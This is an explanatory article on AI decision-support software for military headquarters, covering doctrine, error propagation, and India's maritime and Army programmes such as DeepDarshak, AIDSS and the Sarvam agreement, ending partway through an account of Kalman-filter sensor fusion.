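# AI decision-support platforms for military commanders

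## What decision-support software does in a headquarters

Military decision-support systems are computerised tools that inform human decisions with analyses, recommendations and predictions, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Commanders have long had access to computer models of weather, weapons and whole campaigns. Newer systems take in far more data and sort it with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. Every U.S. combatant command, the top tier of American military headquarters, now holds licences for one such product, the Maven Smart System. The Indian Navy contracted for a maritime one, DeepDarshak, in December 2025.

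### The commander and the staff

A commander decides what a force should achieve, which of several plans it will follow, who carries out each part, and how much risk to accept. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine on command, asks commanders to write one short paragraph of every order themselves. This paragraph, called the commander's intent, states the purpose of the operation and the conditions that should hold when it ends. Subordinates may depart from the plan when it no longer fits the situation, as long as they serve the intent. Commanders can delegate authority, but they remain responsible for what subordinates do with it.

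Most of the remaining work falls to the staff. Staff officers collect reports and maintain the common operational picture, a shared display of where the headquarters believes forces, threats and other relevant objects are. They also keep running estimates, constantly revised assessments of things like how much fuel remains or what the enemy could do by tomorrow. From these they develop courses of action, which are candidate plans for achieving the mission. They test each plan against the enemy's likely responses, compare the results and present them to the commander. After the commander chooses a plan, the staff writes the orders. The U.S. Army calls this sequence the military decision-making process, and other armies follow much the same steps under other names.

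*Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a U.S. Army lessons-learned paper on large-scale combat operations (LSCO), shows how few people do this work. In a division, usually a formation of more than ten thousand soldiers, one cell controls the current fight, another prepares the next one, and a plans cell looks beyond that. The Army authorises nine people for the plans cell and five for the cell preparing the next fight. With the right people, the plans cell needs about two days to take a plan through the whole process, and Harrell considers it unrealistic to do this every day. Exercise observers typically saw divisions skip the step of playing a course of action through before passing it on for targeting.

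### Observe, orient, decide, act

Officers who argue for decision-support software nearly always invoke the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a cycle that Colonel John Boyd of the U.S. Air Force made famous. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* (1996), still current doctrine, bases its theory of command on the loop. A fighter first takes in information about himself, his surroundings and his enemy. He then orients, using estimates, assumptions and judgements to work out what the information means. He decides on that basis, acts, and observes again. The Marine Corps applies the model to any two-sided conflict, from hand-to-hand combat to large formations.

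Speed matters in the decision cycle because the opponent is going through one too. If one commander decides and acts first, the situation changes, and the slower commander's order is based on conditions that no longer exist. The U.S. Army therefore concludes that commanders should decide quickly, even on incomplete information, and should choose a satisfactory plan with acceptable risk over a better one that arrives late.

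*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six functions of decision-support software. A system ingests data into one knowledge base, generates information suited to each user's role, and lets users build their own displays. It also automates steps that carry out a decision, shares the knowledge base with other authorised users, and connects directly to older systems so that nobody has to retype data. In Boyd's cycle, ingesting data is part of observing, generating and displaying information are part of orienting, and automation is part of acting. None of the six functions is deciding, although a system that ranks the options comes close to it.

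### One ship, three services

Suppose a satellite radar image taken at six in the morning shows a vessel at sea. No ship at that position is broadcasting on AIS, the Automatic Identification System by which ships report their identity, position and course. An hour later a coastal radar picks up a slow-moving contact nearby. At half past eight the crew of a patrol aircraft photograph a freighter with its name painted over. The satellite belongs to a military space agency, the radar to the coast guard and the aircraft to the navy.

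Multi-domain operations coordinate action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and this small case already involves four of the five. Definitions vary. In *AI Enabled Planning and Execution of Multi Domain Operations*, Kodikar, an Indian Army colonel, adds the electromagnetic and cognitive domains and would also consider economy, climate and diplomacy, which makes the term so broad that it excludes very little. Coordination is hard if each service keeps its reports in its own system, because three duty officers then each hold part of the information and will combine it only if one of them thinks to call the others.

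A data-centric organisation keeps data in a shared, labelled form that any authorised application can use, not just the system that produced it. One program could then use the time, position and source of all three sightings to calculate whether they are likely to be of the same ship. If so, the program would merge them into a track, which is an estimate of one object's position, movement and identity over time.

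Few headquarters work this way yet. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco looked at two processes that software might speed up, resupplying artillery ammunition and planning air strikes. In both, they found that getting the necessary data was harder than writing the software. Individual units kept much of it in PowerPoint slides and homemade spreadsheets.

### Four kinds of output

The software can then give the staff information about the freighter in four forms, which differ in how anyone would discover an error.

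| Output | Example | How an error would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Describing | A vessel about 90 metres long is at this position, heading north-east at 8 knots | Another sensor looks at the same place |
| Flagging | The vessel has stopped broadcasting AIS and left the usual shipping lane | Someone investigates and finds an innocent cause |
| Forecasting | It will reach the harbour approaches by two in the afternoon | Two o'clock comes |
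| Recommending | Send the northern patrol vessel, not the southern one | Often it never does, because nobody sees how the other choice would have gone |

Other sources classify these functions differently. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts proposed military uses into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, and counts spotting odd ship movements as awareness. Swami's *Use cases for Maritime Surveillance DSS*, a presentation from India's defence research organisation, puts anomaly detection on the same level as track fusion. Flagging deserves its own category because an alert, unlike a description, depends on someone's choice of the threshold at which unusual behaviour counts as suspicious. Swami also points out that a ship can vanish from AIS because of poor reception as well as because its crew has switched the set off.

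Forecasts vary greatly in quality depending on what they predict. Probasco and colleagues accept predictions that rest on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but ask for extra scrutiny of predictions about what people will do. Even weather forecasts, which rest on known physical laws and constant measurement, are reliable only about a week ahead. Software can calculate when the freighter will arrive if it holds its course, but it is less reliable at predicting whether the master intends to hold it.

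A recommendation inherits all of this and adds a judgement about what is worth risking. Recommending the northern patrol vessel means judging it acceptable to leave the northern waters unwatched for half a day. A program can apply such a weighting, but it cannot be held accountable for it. The differences are easy to miss in commercial products because vendors often sell awareness, planning and prediction in one package, and an officer may well see a measured position and a guess about intentions on the same screen.

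### Where decision support meets autonomous weapons

A decision-support system provides information that a person may or may not act on, whereas an autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Probasco and colleagues therefore do not cover anything that physically controls a weapon, such as software that guides a missile in flight or steers a drone swarm.

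Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. They think the omission rests on a mistaken presumption that software leaves human judgement intact if it shapes the use of force without executing it.

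In the Maven Smart System, once a person approves a target, the software sends the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit. Armed forces describe this as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the output before it takes effect. Only that approval separates the arrangement from automatic fire, and its value as a safeguard depends heavily on how much time the person has. An officer who has to clear 120 recommendations in an hour has thirty seconds for each, which is enough to read a label and glance at an image but hardly enough to check where the coordinates came from or whether a second source confirms them. People working at that pace are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

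Some equipment can either support an operator's decision to fire or fire automatically, depending on a setting. The American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically in the 1980s if their operators switched that mode on.

The distinction is still useful. A proposal to deliver ammunition does not fire a weapon, and in the case of the freighter, a patrol vessel may need hours to arrive, and its crew will look for themselves before anyone uses force. But an officer's approval is weak evidence of human judgement unless one also knows what the officer could have found out in the time available and whether refusing was a real option.

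### The case for speed, and the objection to it

A common argument for these tools is that armies collect data faster than people can analyse it. Agnihotri, an Indian Army officer, writes in the presentation *Geospatial AI as the Backbone of Network-Centric Warfare* that armies no longer lack sensors, and that the bottleneck is the time between data and decision. He says the volume of surveillance data grows exponentially while the human capacity to analyse it grows linearly. He gives no figures for either, but it is hard to dispute that data is outgrowing that capacity, since an army can buy cameras faster than it can train people to watch the footage.

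Under American doctrine, a day's planned air strikes take 72 hours to prepare. Planners turn guidance into objectives, choose and rank targets, and match each one to a weapon, an aircraft, a crew, escorts and refuelling tankers. Then they write an order covering every flight. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that planners have mostly kept the target list in spreadsheets and slides, which different commands struggled to keep consistent. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly grow frustrated because a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent had to wait three or four days. Aircraft on alert could strike a few such targets, but not dozens.

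Staff spend hours reconciling copies of a spreadsheet, which contributes nothing to anyone's judgement, so software that saved those hours would clearly help. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the air-planning system that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose does not exist yet. They extrapolate from Maven, which they say allowed 20 people to do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

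Faster processing does not by itself produce better decisions. The U.S. Army says the advantage goes to commanders who consistently make *appropriate* decisions faster than their opponents. It also distinguishes accepting a risk from gambling, which it defines as risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome. A headquarters that shortens its decision cycle could end up gambling more often.

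More information improves decisions only up to a point, after which they get worse, according to organisational research cited by Matei and Reed (2025) in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*. Matei and Reed, who favour AI decision-support tools, conclude that software should filter what reaches each level of command. That seems right, but a filter reflects someone's judgement of what matters, and the officer who relies on it cannot tell what it has left out.

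Filters and sensors cannot remove all uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting where an enemy will move to predicting a round of rock, paper, scissors. Watching more rounds may show how often a player chooses each move, but not which move comes next. Figures can also mislead because they measure the wrong thing, and processing them faster does not fix that. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, cites the Vietnam War "body count", the tally of enemy dead that U.S. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used to measure progress.

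Much of the software's value therefore depends on how a headquarters uses the time it saves. Harrell's planners were skipping the step in which they test a plan against the enemy's replies. They could spend an hour saved on formatting slides on that step, or on producing more plans that are equally untested. CSET warns in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that organisations may decide hastily, or with too few people, because they overrate the software. The argument that the software is useful because it saves time is strongest when a decision depends on facts about one's own side that somebody already has, such as stocks, routes or available aircraft, and it weakens the more the decision depends on the enemy's intentions.

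### From data to decision

In the freighter example, the work has five steps. Sensors and units supply data. Software combines the data into tracks, compares the tracks with a pattern of normal behaviour to raise alerts, and uses the alerts to make forecasts and recommendations. A person then decides. Each step mostly uses the previous step's output without checking it. If the software attaches the satellite's detection to the wrong ship, the alert identifies an innocent vessel and the patrol boat sails to the wrong place, even though the recommendation was sound given its inputs.

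Small error rates add up along such a chain. If each of the four links before the human decision were right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about 81% of the time. In practice, the links differ in reliability and their errors are not independent, and a later link sometimes reveals an earlier mistake, as the aircraft's photograph might here. But an officer who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether any link has failed, or which one.

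## DeepDarshak and India's other decision-support programmes

On 4 December 2025, the Indian Navy signed a contract with Crimson Energy, a New Delhi start-up, to develop DeepDarshak. No public source shows that a working system exists yet. PSU Connect's *Indian Navy & Crimson Energy Sign Contract to Develop AI-Based Maritime System* (2025) lists the aims as better real-time situational awareness, operational efficiency and strategic decision-making. These aims would fit almost any headquarters software, and they don't specify which sensors will supply the data, who will use DeepDarshak, or whether it will recommend actions or only describe ships.

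### What is public about DeepDarshak

Indian Masterminds' *Indian Navy Signs Pact With Crimson Energy* gives a much longer list of features. According to the article, DeepDarshak will combine data from radars, satellites, unmanned craft and fleet reports, flag vessels that behave suspiciously, and help the Navy allocate missions and resources, assess risks and forecast trends for long-term strategy. Indian Defense News' *Indian Navy Signs Contract With Crimson Energy* (2025) gives a shorter list that also includes data fusion, early detection of anomalies and mission planning. It names illegal fishing, smuggling and piracy among the threats to watch for.

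Neither outlet attributes these features to the Navy or the company. If the longer list is right, DeepDarshak would describe, flag, forecast and recommend. But these are planned features at best, since Indian Masterminds writes about what the system will do "once operational".

Crimson Energy came to the contract through iDEX (Innovations for Defence Excellence), a defence ministry scheme in which start-ups compete to solve problems for the armed forces. The firm has won at least twice. In September 2021 it won with an "Integrated Maritime Domain Awareness Platform for Detecting Anomalies using AI/ML", according to the Defence Innovation Organisation's *Results of Open Challenge 2.0* (2021). Maritime domain awareness means knowing what is happening at sea. In April 2024 the firm was one of two winners of a challenge on AI-based smart ship operations, according to the organisation's *Results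 for iDEX Indian Navy- PRIME* (2024).

Press accounts call Crimson Energy an iDEX winner but do not say which win led to DeepDarshak, and the Navy, iDEX and the company do not seem to have said either. The 2021 entry is the better match because its title describes roughly what the press says DeepDarshak will do, whereas "smart ship operations" suggests software for running a single vessel. If the 2021 entry did become DeepDarshak, more than four years passed between the win and the development contract.

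As of late 2026, no trial, delivery or test result for DeepDarshak appears to be public. The contract's value, its delivery date and the tests the software must pass before the Navy accepts it also appear to be unpublished. A development contract pays for building something the Navy can then try out, and comes before any purchase. Some iDEX projects have reached the purchase stage. By 30 June 2026, iDEX had recorded procurement orders for products including a system that monitors running machinery aboard submarines for early signs of wear.

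### Other software for watching the sea

India already has maritime surveillance and planning systems that DeepDarshak could build on. According to CENJOWS (2026), a New Delhi think tank on joint warfare, the country's Coastal Surveillance Network links radar stations, AIS receivers, cameras and vessel traffic systems along the coast and on the islands. The Navy can also draw on radar-imaging and signals-intelligence satellites, and an information fusion centre for the Indian Ocean has links with more than 65 international partners. An AI laboratory of the government's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) has built two maritime systems, Trigun and IMSAS. CENJOWS credits them with multi-sensor fusion and AI-assisted mission planning, two of the main features the press attributes to DeepDarshak.

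The Coast Guard is seeking similar software through an iDEX challenge, *Maritime Security Analytics Software (MSAS) with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. The challenge is more informative than anything published about DeepDarshak because it sets out what the present network cannot do. Coastal radar gives a vessel's position and movement but not its type or activity. Watchkeepers have to point the cameras by hand, and the network does not automatically photograph ships tracked by radar or AIS. The Coast Guard wants the new software to classify vessels and their activities and to match camera images to existing tracks.

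The Navy has at least one more platform of this kind, TRIDENT-SAMUDRA, which monitors and analyses activity at sea in real time. The Navy showed it at an AI summit in New Delhi in 2026, according to Indian Masterminds' *TRIDENT-SAMUDRA Explained*. In April 2022, a Navy spokesperson told Majumdar (2022), of the defence publication Janes, that the service already had around 30 AI projects under way, including some on maritime domain awareness and decision-making.

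These systems may complement one another. The Coast Guard mostly works closer to shore than the Navy, and a research laboratory's prototype can contribute to a commercial product. But no public document explains how the systems relate to one another, or whether an alert in one would appear in another.

### The Army's 2022 request for a single system

The Army has published far more about what it wants. In October 2022, its information systems directorate issued a 57-page *Request for Information (RFI) for Army Integrated Decision Support System (AIDSS)* under the name of India's Ministry of Defence. The RFI asked companies what they could build, without committing the Army to buy anything.

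The Army had in mind one web application for every level of command from the battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, to the corps, which controls tens of thousands. It expected about 3,000 people to use the application at the same time. Staff officers would collect and process the data in their own modules, and commanders would see the results on dashboards, as four pictures:

- **Readiness:** the people, weapons and vehicles that a unit should have, compared with what it holds and what is under repair, along with its state of training.
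- **Operations:** where the Army's own units are, and how far each phase of a plan has progressed.
- **Intelligence:** the enemy's strength, positions, equipment and movements.
- **Logistics:** stocks of fuel, ammunition and other supplies, and how long they would last in a given kind of fighting and terrain.

Most of the data would come from applications the Army already runs, through automatic links where possible. Staff would import files from older software that cannot connect, and type in data that no system holds. Other services and government agencies would also contribute data. Units that lose their connection to the Army's network would keep working on a lightweight version and synchronise it later.

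Two of the requirements address errors that pass unnoticed from one step to the next. Every database table must have a field showing whether an authorised person has validated an entry, and the software must display that status whenever someone retrieves the data. The people who enter data may not validate it themselves. An officer looking at a figure for ammunition stocks would therefore at least know whether anyone had checked it.

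To handle conflicting reports, the software would time-stamp incoming data, compare reports about the same thing and keep only the updated information, although staff could override this and keep the conflicting versions. The Army did not specify whether the stamp would record when somebody saw the thing or when the report arrived. The rule works in the first case, but in the second, a late copy of an old report could displace a newer sighting.

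For analysis, the Army asked mainly for tools that help staff calculate. The software would work out lines of sight, slopes and the shortest route across a map, and compare current data with past events. It would also run "staff checks", which work out how one quantity affects another. A staff officer might use one to see whether a brigade has enough fuel for its next march.

The Army wanted the software to help commanders arrive at courses of action "without generation/ suggestion of the same by the software application". But in the same document, it also wanted the system to help rule out less viable options, and wanted the system's data to be ready for AI that would identify patterns, predict them and generate options "at a later stage". The ban on machine-made plans therefore seems to apply only to the first version. Ruling out options is also close to recommending, since a commander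 who sees only two of five plans has had part of the choice made for him.

The Army's questions to vendors about AI were mostly open-ended. It asked how AI could sort large volumes of text, video, images and audio, how vendors would build in predictive analysis, and what industry examples they could offer. It also asked whether users could set their own alert thresholds. Vendors were to mark clearly which data and modules AI would use and protect them against poisoning, in which an attacker plants false data so that a model learns the wrong patterns.

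The testing requirements were stricter, but they covered only the software's performance, reliability and security. The vendor would have to pay an independent tester, set up a test facility in the Army's project office, and test the modules under maximum load. The Army Cyber Group would examine the source code for weaknesses. Vendors also had to state response times for different queries and the mean time between failures. The Army set no standard for how often predictions had to be right, and left vendors to propose their own evaluation methods. That omission was reasonable in 2022 because the AI was to be added later, but a system that passed all these tests could still mislead a commander once it included AI.

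### What the Army says it used in Operation Sindoor

Operation Sindoor was India's military campaign against Pakistan from 7 to 10 May 2025. Five months later, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni described the software used in it at a briefing in New Delhi, according to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025). Sahni by then headed the Army's electronics and mechanical engineers. He had previously run the directorate that developed some of the tools, so he knew the software well but was not a disinterested judge of it.

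Sahni said that around 23 applications together produced a common operational, intelligence and logistics picture. Three of the four pictures in the 2022 request have almost the same names. He did not mention AIDSS, and his account suggests that the Army assembled the picture from many separate programs. AI combined data from multiple sensors and sources. The Army also used small language models, which are compact versions of the large language models trained on text to answer questions, summarise and draft. AI helped staff assess threats, analyse intelligence and review the events of the previous three hours. At the joint control centre, software drew heat maps to show where resources should go first.

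Sahni gave details of two applications. One, which the Army developed with the India Meteorological Department, forecast the weather deep into Pakistani territory 72 hours ahead. Artillery crews need such forecasts to aim because wind, temperature and air pressure alter a shell's path, especially at long range. This claim is the easiest on Sahni's list to believe, since three days is well within the range of useful weather forecasts and the Army could check each one afterwards, at least against satellite data.

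The other application collated electronic intelligence, which is information about radars and other equipment gathered from the signals they emit. The developers trained its model on about 26 years of data from Indian agencies and armed services. Sahni said it could track the adversary's sensors, including their frequencies, signatures and movements, and which units held them. Sahni also said it had achieved over 90 per cent accuracy.

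It is not clear what the 90% accuracy figure measures. Recognising a type of radar from its signal is much easier than identifying the unit that operates it, so a single figure can't describe both. In Rediff's report, Sahni did not say whether the figure came from the fighting or from a test on stored recordings. Accuracy could differ greatly between the two, because armed forces reserve some radar settings for wartime so that nobody has recordings of them. Where targets are rare, even a system with high accuracy can produce many false alarms. The claim may still be correct, but it comes from a former head of the directorate that developed the system, and no published test supports it.

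The Navy has made a similar claim about the destroyer INS Surat, again based on an officer's assessment of his own ship. Captain Sandeep Shorey, who commanded it, said it performed well in surveillance, threat assessment and coordination during the operation, according to Indian Defense News' *INS Surat Pioneers AI-Enabled Warfare In Indian Navy's Operational Debut* (2026). The ship's AI tools filtered sensor data for the officers on board, and the outlet calls this the Navy's first use of AI in a live operation.

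The boldest claim is that Akashteer, the Army's automated system for controlling air defences, intercepted and neutralised every incoming projectile on 9 and 10 May. Mehndiratta and Suryavanshi, in *Battlefield of the future*, cite a government press release for this claim. Even if it is true, it is as much evidence of how well the guns and missiles performed as of how well the software directed them.

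Sahni said that the Army kept a human in the loop throughout. Rediff explains the phrase as humans remaining "actively involved" in decisions, which is looser than requiring a person to approve every output. That description covers both an officer who reads a heat map and one who approves a target. The public accounts do not specify who had to approve what.

### EKAM and Kautilya

After the conflict, the Army put much of its effort into language tools and the data they need. EKAM gives soldiers and staff access to AI on the Army's own air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. Aviation & Defence Universe lists its functions as chat, translation, summaries, drafting documents and presentations, and answering questions using stored documents. Most of that is office work, but it could matter a good deal to a headquarters whose officers spend hours preparing presentations.

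The Army had earlier used an iDEX challenge, *AI as a Service along with Infra Setup*, to ask industry for this kind of platform, a single source of AI services for many applications. It is unclear whether EKAM came out of that challenge.

A companion tool, Sama Drishti, comes closer to command decisions. Lieutenant General Harsh Chhibber, the Army's director-general of information systems, described it in an interview for *The future in the present* (Bhattacharjya, 2026). A user asks a question in ordinary language, and the software retrieves only the data that the user's role permits and answers with a written assessment or a map. Chhibber compared it to a digital staff officer. The comparison is generous, because a commander can ask a human staff officer where a number came from and can learn what kinds of mistakes to expect.

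The Army also wants a language model of its own, Ekam LLM. In October 2025 Sahni promised that a military language model would be tested, validated and fully functional within six months. Ekam LLM was still in development when Chhibber spoke to Bhattacharjya in January 2026, about ten weeks before that deadline. Large-scale tools for predicting the outcome of operations, the demand for supplies and the condition of equipment were also still in development. The Army had already asked vendors in 2022 for software to forecast maintenance needs and predict which vehicles would be roadworthy.

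Chhibber blamed the delay in prediction on data. Such tools need a steady supply of consistent data from every formation, and the Army is still converting paper files and isolated databases into structured records. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco met the same obstacle in American headquarters.

The Indian Army's Kautilya application lets soldiers enter data on a tablet where the data arises, then shows the results to commanders on dashboards that they can also query in ordinary language. Indian Masterminds' *Indian Army Kautilya Application Launched* lists personnel, weapons, equipment, training, rations and operational readiness among the subjects it covers. These overlap heavily with the readiness picture in the 2022 request. In the statement Indian Masterminds quotes, the Army puts structured data first and refers to an "AI-ready ecosystem", so the dashboards may be less important than the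 data. However, if a unit reports a broken lorry as serviceable, the dashboard will be as misleading as a paper return.

Chhibber also told Bhattacharjya that the Army works on the principles of human in the loop and human on the loop. The latter usually means that a person supervises a system and can intervene but need not approve each action. He said that command authority stays firmly with human commanders, but also that "fully autonomous combat roles and delayering of decision-making is in progress". The two statements are hard to reconcile. He may have meant that the Army is developing autonomous systems while keeping people in charge of the present ones, in which case his assurance would be true today but might not hold over the next decade.

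### The Sarvam agreement

In late October 2026 Sarvam, an AI company from Bengaluru, signed a five-year memorandum of understanding with Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, the defence ministry body that coordinates the Army, Navy and Air Force. Hindustan Times reported that Sarvam will design, develop and deploy applications for operations, training and decision support. All three services will have access to the same underlying models, infrastructure for AI agents, and systems for interpreting maps and images. The company said that it would focus on decision support, target acquisition and data fusion "across the sensor-to-shooter loop", and that people would keep oversight of operational decisions. A division called Chanakya, isolated from the rest of the firm, will do the work, as Das also reports in *Sarvam To Set Up AI Framework For Forces*.

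The agreement is a framework, and individual projects still have to follow. Chanakya's models will include Sarvam 105B, a language model with 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Sarvam says it trained the model from scratch in India, with resources from the government's IndiaAI Mission. In a February 2026 document, the Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, put the financial and computing support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore, or about 2.5 billion rupees.

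Officials and journalists give several reasons for wanting "sovereign" models, which India builds and runs itself. Mint lists where the data is stored, who controls software updates, who has access, and how far the armed forces depend on an outside provider. Business Today (2026) pointed to the public dispute between the American company Anthropic and the U.S. government that followed the reported use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in U.S. military operations. A foreign army that relies on the same supplier has even less influence than the Pentagon over how it can use the model. The Press Information Bureau adds the economic argument that home-grown AI makes the country more resilient and spreads access to the technology. Language coverage is another reason, since Sarvam's speech-recognition models cover all 22 languages listed in India's constitution.

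These are good reasons to care about who controls the software, but they don't affect whether its answers are correct. Mint likewise notes that the actual advantages depend on how the models perform in specific applications. A weaker model under Indian control might be the right choice for planning a war, but a better foreign model might suit routine document translation, where running it on an isolated network could make it less harmful than its critics fear.

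The Hindustan Times commentary *Enabling AI to win India's wars* calls the agreement a great step forward but doubts that Sarvam can yet do what it has announced. To find targets, software must compare satellite images with a catalogue of known installations, ships and aircraft, and combine the result with radar, drone and electronic intelligence. According to the commentary, Sarvam, which builds language models, lacks these capabilities and will presumably have to develop them, along with much more computing power, to build targeting and combat-management systems.

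The same commentary raises a problem that more computers would not solve. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so an Indian commander has to consider which targets might lead Pakistan to escalate. The software could have those limits built in, or it could list every target it finds and leave the person in the loop to hold back. Building in the limits requires somebody to write down in advance, in a form a machine can use, a judgement that governments usually prefer to keep vague. Leaving them out means officers must make that judgement while working through a long list under time pressure. Neither option would be alarming for an ordinary supply problem, but in targeting, a technically correct recommendation could be disastrous.

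### How far along each programme is

The programmes differ more in maturity than their publicity suggests. The table gives each one's latest publicly reported stage, though classified work may be further along.

| Programme | Service | Main function | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDarshak | Navy | Combining maritime data and flagging anomalies, according to unattributed press accounts | Development contract, December 2025 |
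| TRIDENT-SAMUDRA | Navy | Monitoring activity at sea | On show at a summit in 2026 |
| Maritime Security Analytics Software | Coast Guard | Classifying vessels and matching camera images to tracks | iDEX challenge |
| Trigun and IMSAS | DRDO | Data fusion and mission planning | Developed; extent of use unclear |
| AIDSS | Army | Readiness, operations, intelligence and logistics pictures | Request for information, October 2022 |
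| Applications in Operation Sindoor | Army | Data fusion, weather forecasts, electronic intelligence | In use during the conflict, May 2025 |
| EKAM | Army | Language tools and other AI services | Platform available; its own language model in development in January 2026 |
| Sama Drishti | Army | Answering commanders' questions from operational data | Among the Army's existing products in January 2026 |
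| Kautilya | Army | Data entry at source, dashboards | Launched |
| Sarvam agreement | All three | Shared models, decision support, target acquisition | Five-year framework, October 2026 |

The Army's tools are the furthest along, and they mainly gather and display information the force already has. The features that would most directly change a commander's decision, such as predicting the outcome of an operation or allocating missions at sea, belong to software that is still in development or that only the press has described. Publicity tends to obscure this difference by counting everything together. *Digitalisation 3.0*, a volume on the Army's modernisation, documents 100 applications, according to Organiser's *Digitalisation 3.0 and the rise of an AI-ready Indian Army* (2025), but the entries include jammers carried by tethered drones, which are not decision-support tools.

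### Too slow, or too scattered?

Analysts who spoke to Bhattacharjya want the armed forces to adopt AI faster to keep India's technological gap with China and the United States from widening. Spending figures support their concern. In 2022 the government promised each service ₹100 crore (about $12 million) a year for AI, and it has since announced some further funds. Bhattacharjya compares this with estimates of at least $2–3 billion a year for China and about $13 billion for the United States. Such estimates vary widely, and countries count different things as military AI, but these differences are unlikely to account for a gap of that size.

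Retired Army Lieutenant General Raj Shukla cites Ukraine as the model. He told Bhattacharjya that AI had cut decision-making there to "nanoseconds" and that Ukrainian forces could detect and hit a moving target within five to six minutes. "Nanoseconds" can only be a figure of speech. The targeting time is a serious comparison, but it concerns finding and striking vehicles along a front. It does not show that the same software would help a naval headquarters choose better patrol areas or a corps commander choose a better plan.

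Officials have answered the charge of slowness in part by denying it. When journalists asked about China and Pakistan, Sahni said, "We are well on top of developments in AI." Chhibber gave a more useful answer, saying that the Army has to digitise its records first because predictive AI depends on them. This seems right, since buying more models would not help a division whose vehicle records are on paper. But it doesn't explain why the tools that already work on digital data, such as the electronic-intelligence application, have no published evaluation. India's armed forces have a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, yet none of the public accounts of these programmes reports a result under it.

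A second worry is that the services are duplicating work. At sea, at least four projects aim to combine sensor data and pick out suspicious ships. On land, the Army is developing Ekam LLM while the headquarters above it has arranged access to Sarvam's models for all three services, and reports of the agreement do not explain how the two relate. In April 2026 Business Today relayed an Economic Times report, based on unnamed sources, that a centre of excellence was planned to develop more AI for surveillance and decision support. Some overlap is useful because competing prototypes let a buyer find out which works best, but only if someone tests them on the same data, and there is no public sign of such a comparison.

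Officials acknowledge the need for integration. General Upendra Dwivedi, the Army chief, said in January 2026 that the three services would in future be able to connect to the same systems. In October, the Navy's vice chief, Vice Admiral Ajay Kochhar, described the similar aim of a networked force able to operate in several domains, according to Rediff's *Laser weapons, AI and quantum tech on Navy's modernisation agenda* (2026). He said one of the Navy's guiding ideas for new technology was "spiral development", which means fielding an early version and improving it in rounds.

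The Sarvam agreement is the most concrete step so far towards reducing duplication, since lessons from one service's project could carry over to the next, but mistakes could carry over as well. If the Army, Navy and Air Force all use one model to interpret images and it mistakes a type of fishing boat for a military craft, three headquarters may report the same error and each may take the others' reports as confirmation.

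## Combining sensor reports into one picture

Several headquarters can mistake one error for several confirmations because reports often lose the record of their origin as they pass between systems. To turn raw reports into tracks, software reads each report, converts it to a common format, and aligns it with other reports in time and place. It then works out which ship the report concerns, updates the estimate of that ship's position, and attaches an identity.

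### Making reports comparable

The three sightings of the freighter reach the headquarters in different forms. A radar delivers a range and a bearing every few seconds. A satellite operator delivers an image and a list of detections, perhaps hours after the satellite has passed. An aircrew sends a photograph with a few lines of text. Programmers usually write a small program for each source that reads its output and keeps the original. A data model then sets the fields that every report must have. For ships, these include at least the position, its uncertainty, the time of the observation, the sensor, and the ship's identity if known. All later calculations depend on the uncertainty, which is easy to leave out because a dot on a map looks complete without it.

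Two databases can also use the same field name for different things. In September 2026 the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which warns merchant ships of threats in Middle Eastern waters, gave two figures for traffic through the Strait of Hormuz: single digits in each direction, from independent tracking data, and about 30 ships a day, from U.S. naval data. A footnote explains that the naval figure covers only ships that crossed with help from U.S. forces, while the other covers only cargo ships above a certain size that crossed without that help. The two figures are therefore closer to parts of a total than to competing estimates, but a program that matches columns by name would treat them as conflicting.

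Much of India's civilian maritime data has similar problems. *Data Analytics Contextualised to India's Maritime Imperatives* (Mishra, 2026) quotes the statistics ministry, which told departments in April 2026 that AI tools cannot infer missing context as a human analyst can. The tools need explicit definitions and machine-readable provenance (a record of where each item came from).

Timing differences between reports can cause large errors. A freighter at 8 knots covers almost 15 km in an hour, so its positions at six and at half past eight are 37 km apart even if every sensor is perfect. The software has to shift all the sightings along the ship's estimated course to a common time before comparing them. A clock that is five minutes off misplaces the ship by 1.2 km. If somebody enters Indian time and the program reads it as Universal Time, which is five and a half hours behind, the error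 is about 80 km. Even the sensors on a single machine run at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that detects objects about 30 times a second but updates its three-dimensional map only about twice a second.

Positions need similar care. A radar measures direction relative to its own antenna, so if the antenna is misaligned by one degree, the reported position of a ship 50 km away is off by almost 900 metres. Averaging many reports from that radar does not help, because they are all wrong in the same direction.

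### Predicting, matching and updating

Once reports are comparable, the software has to decide whether a new one belongs to an existing track. The Kalman filter, a widely used method for this, alternates between predicting where an object should be and correcting the prediction with the next observation. For each track, the filter stores a best estimate $x$ and a variance $P$. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be.

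In one dimension, and with the ship's speed $v$ treated as known, the prediction for a time $\Delta t$ later is

$$x^- = x + v\,\Delta t, \qquad P^- = P + Q.$$

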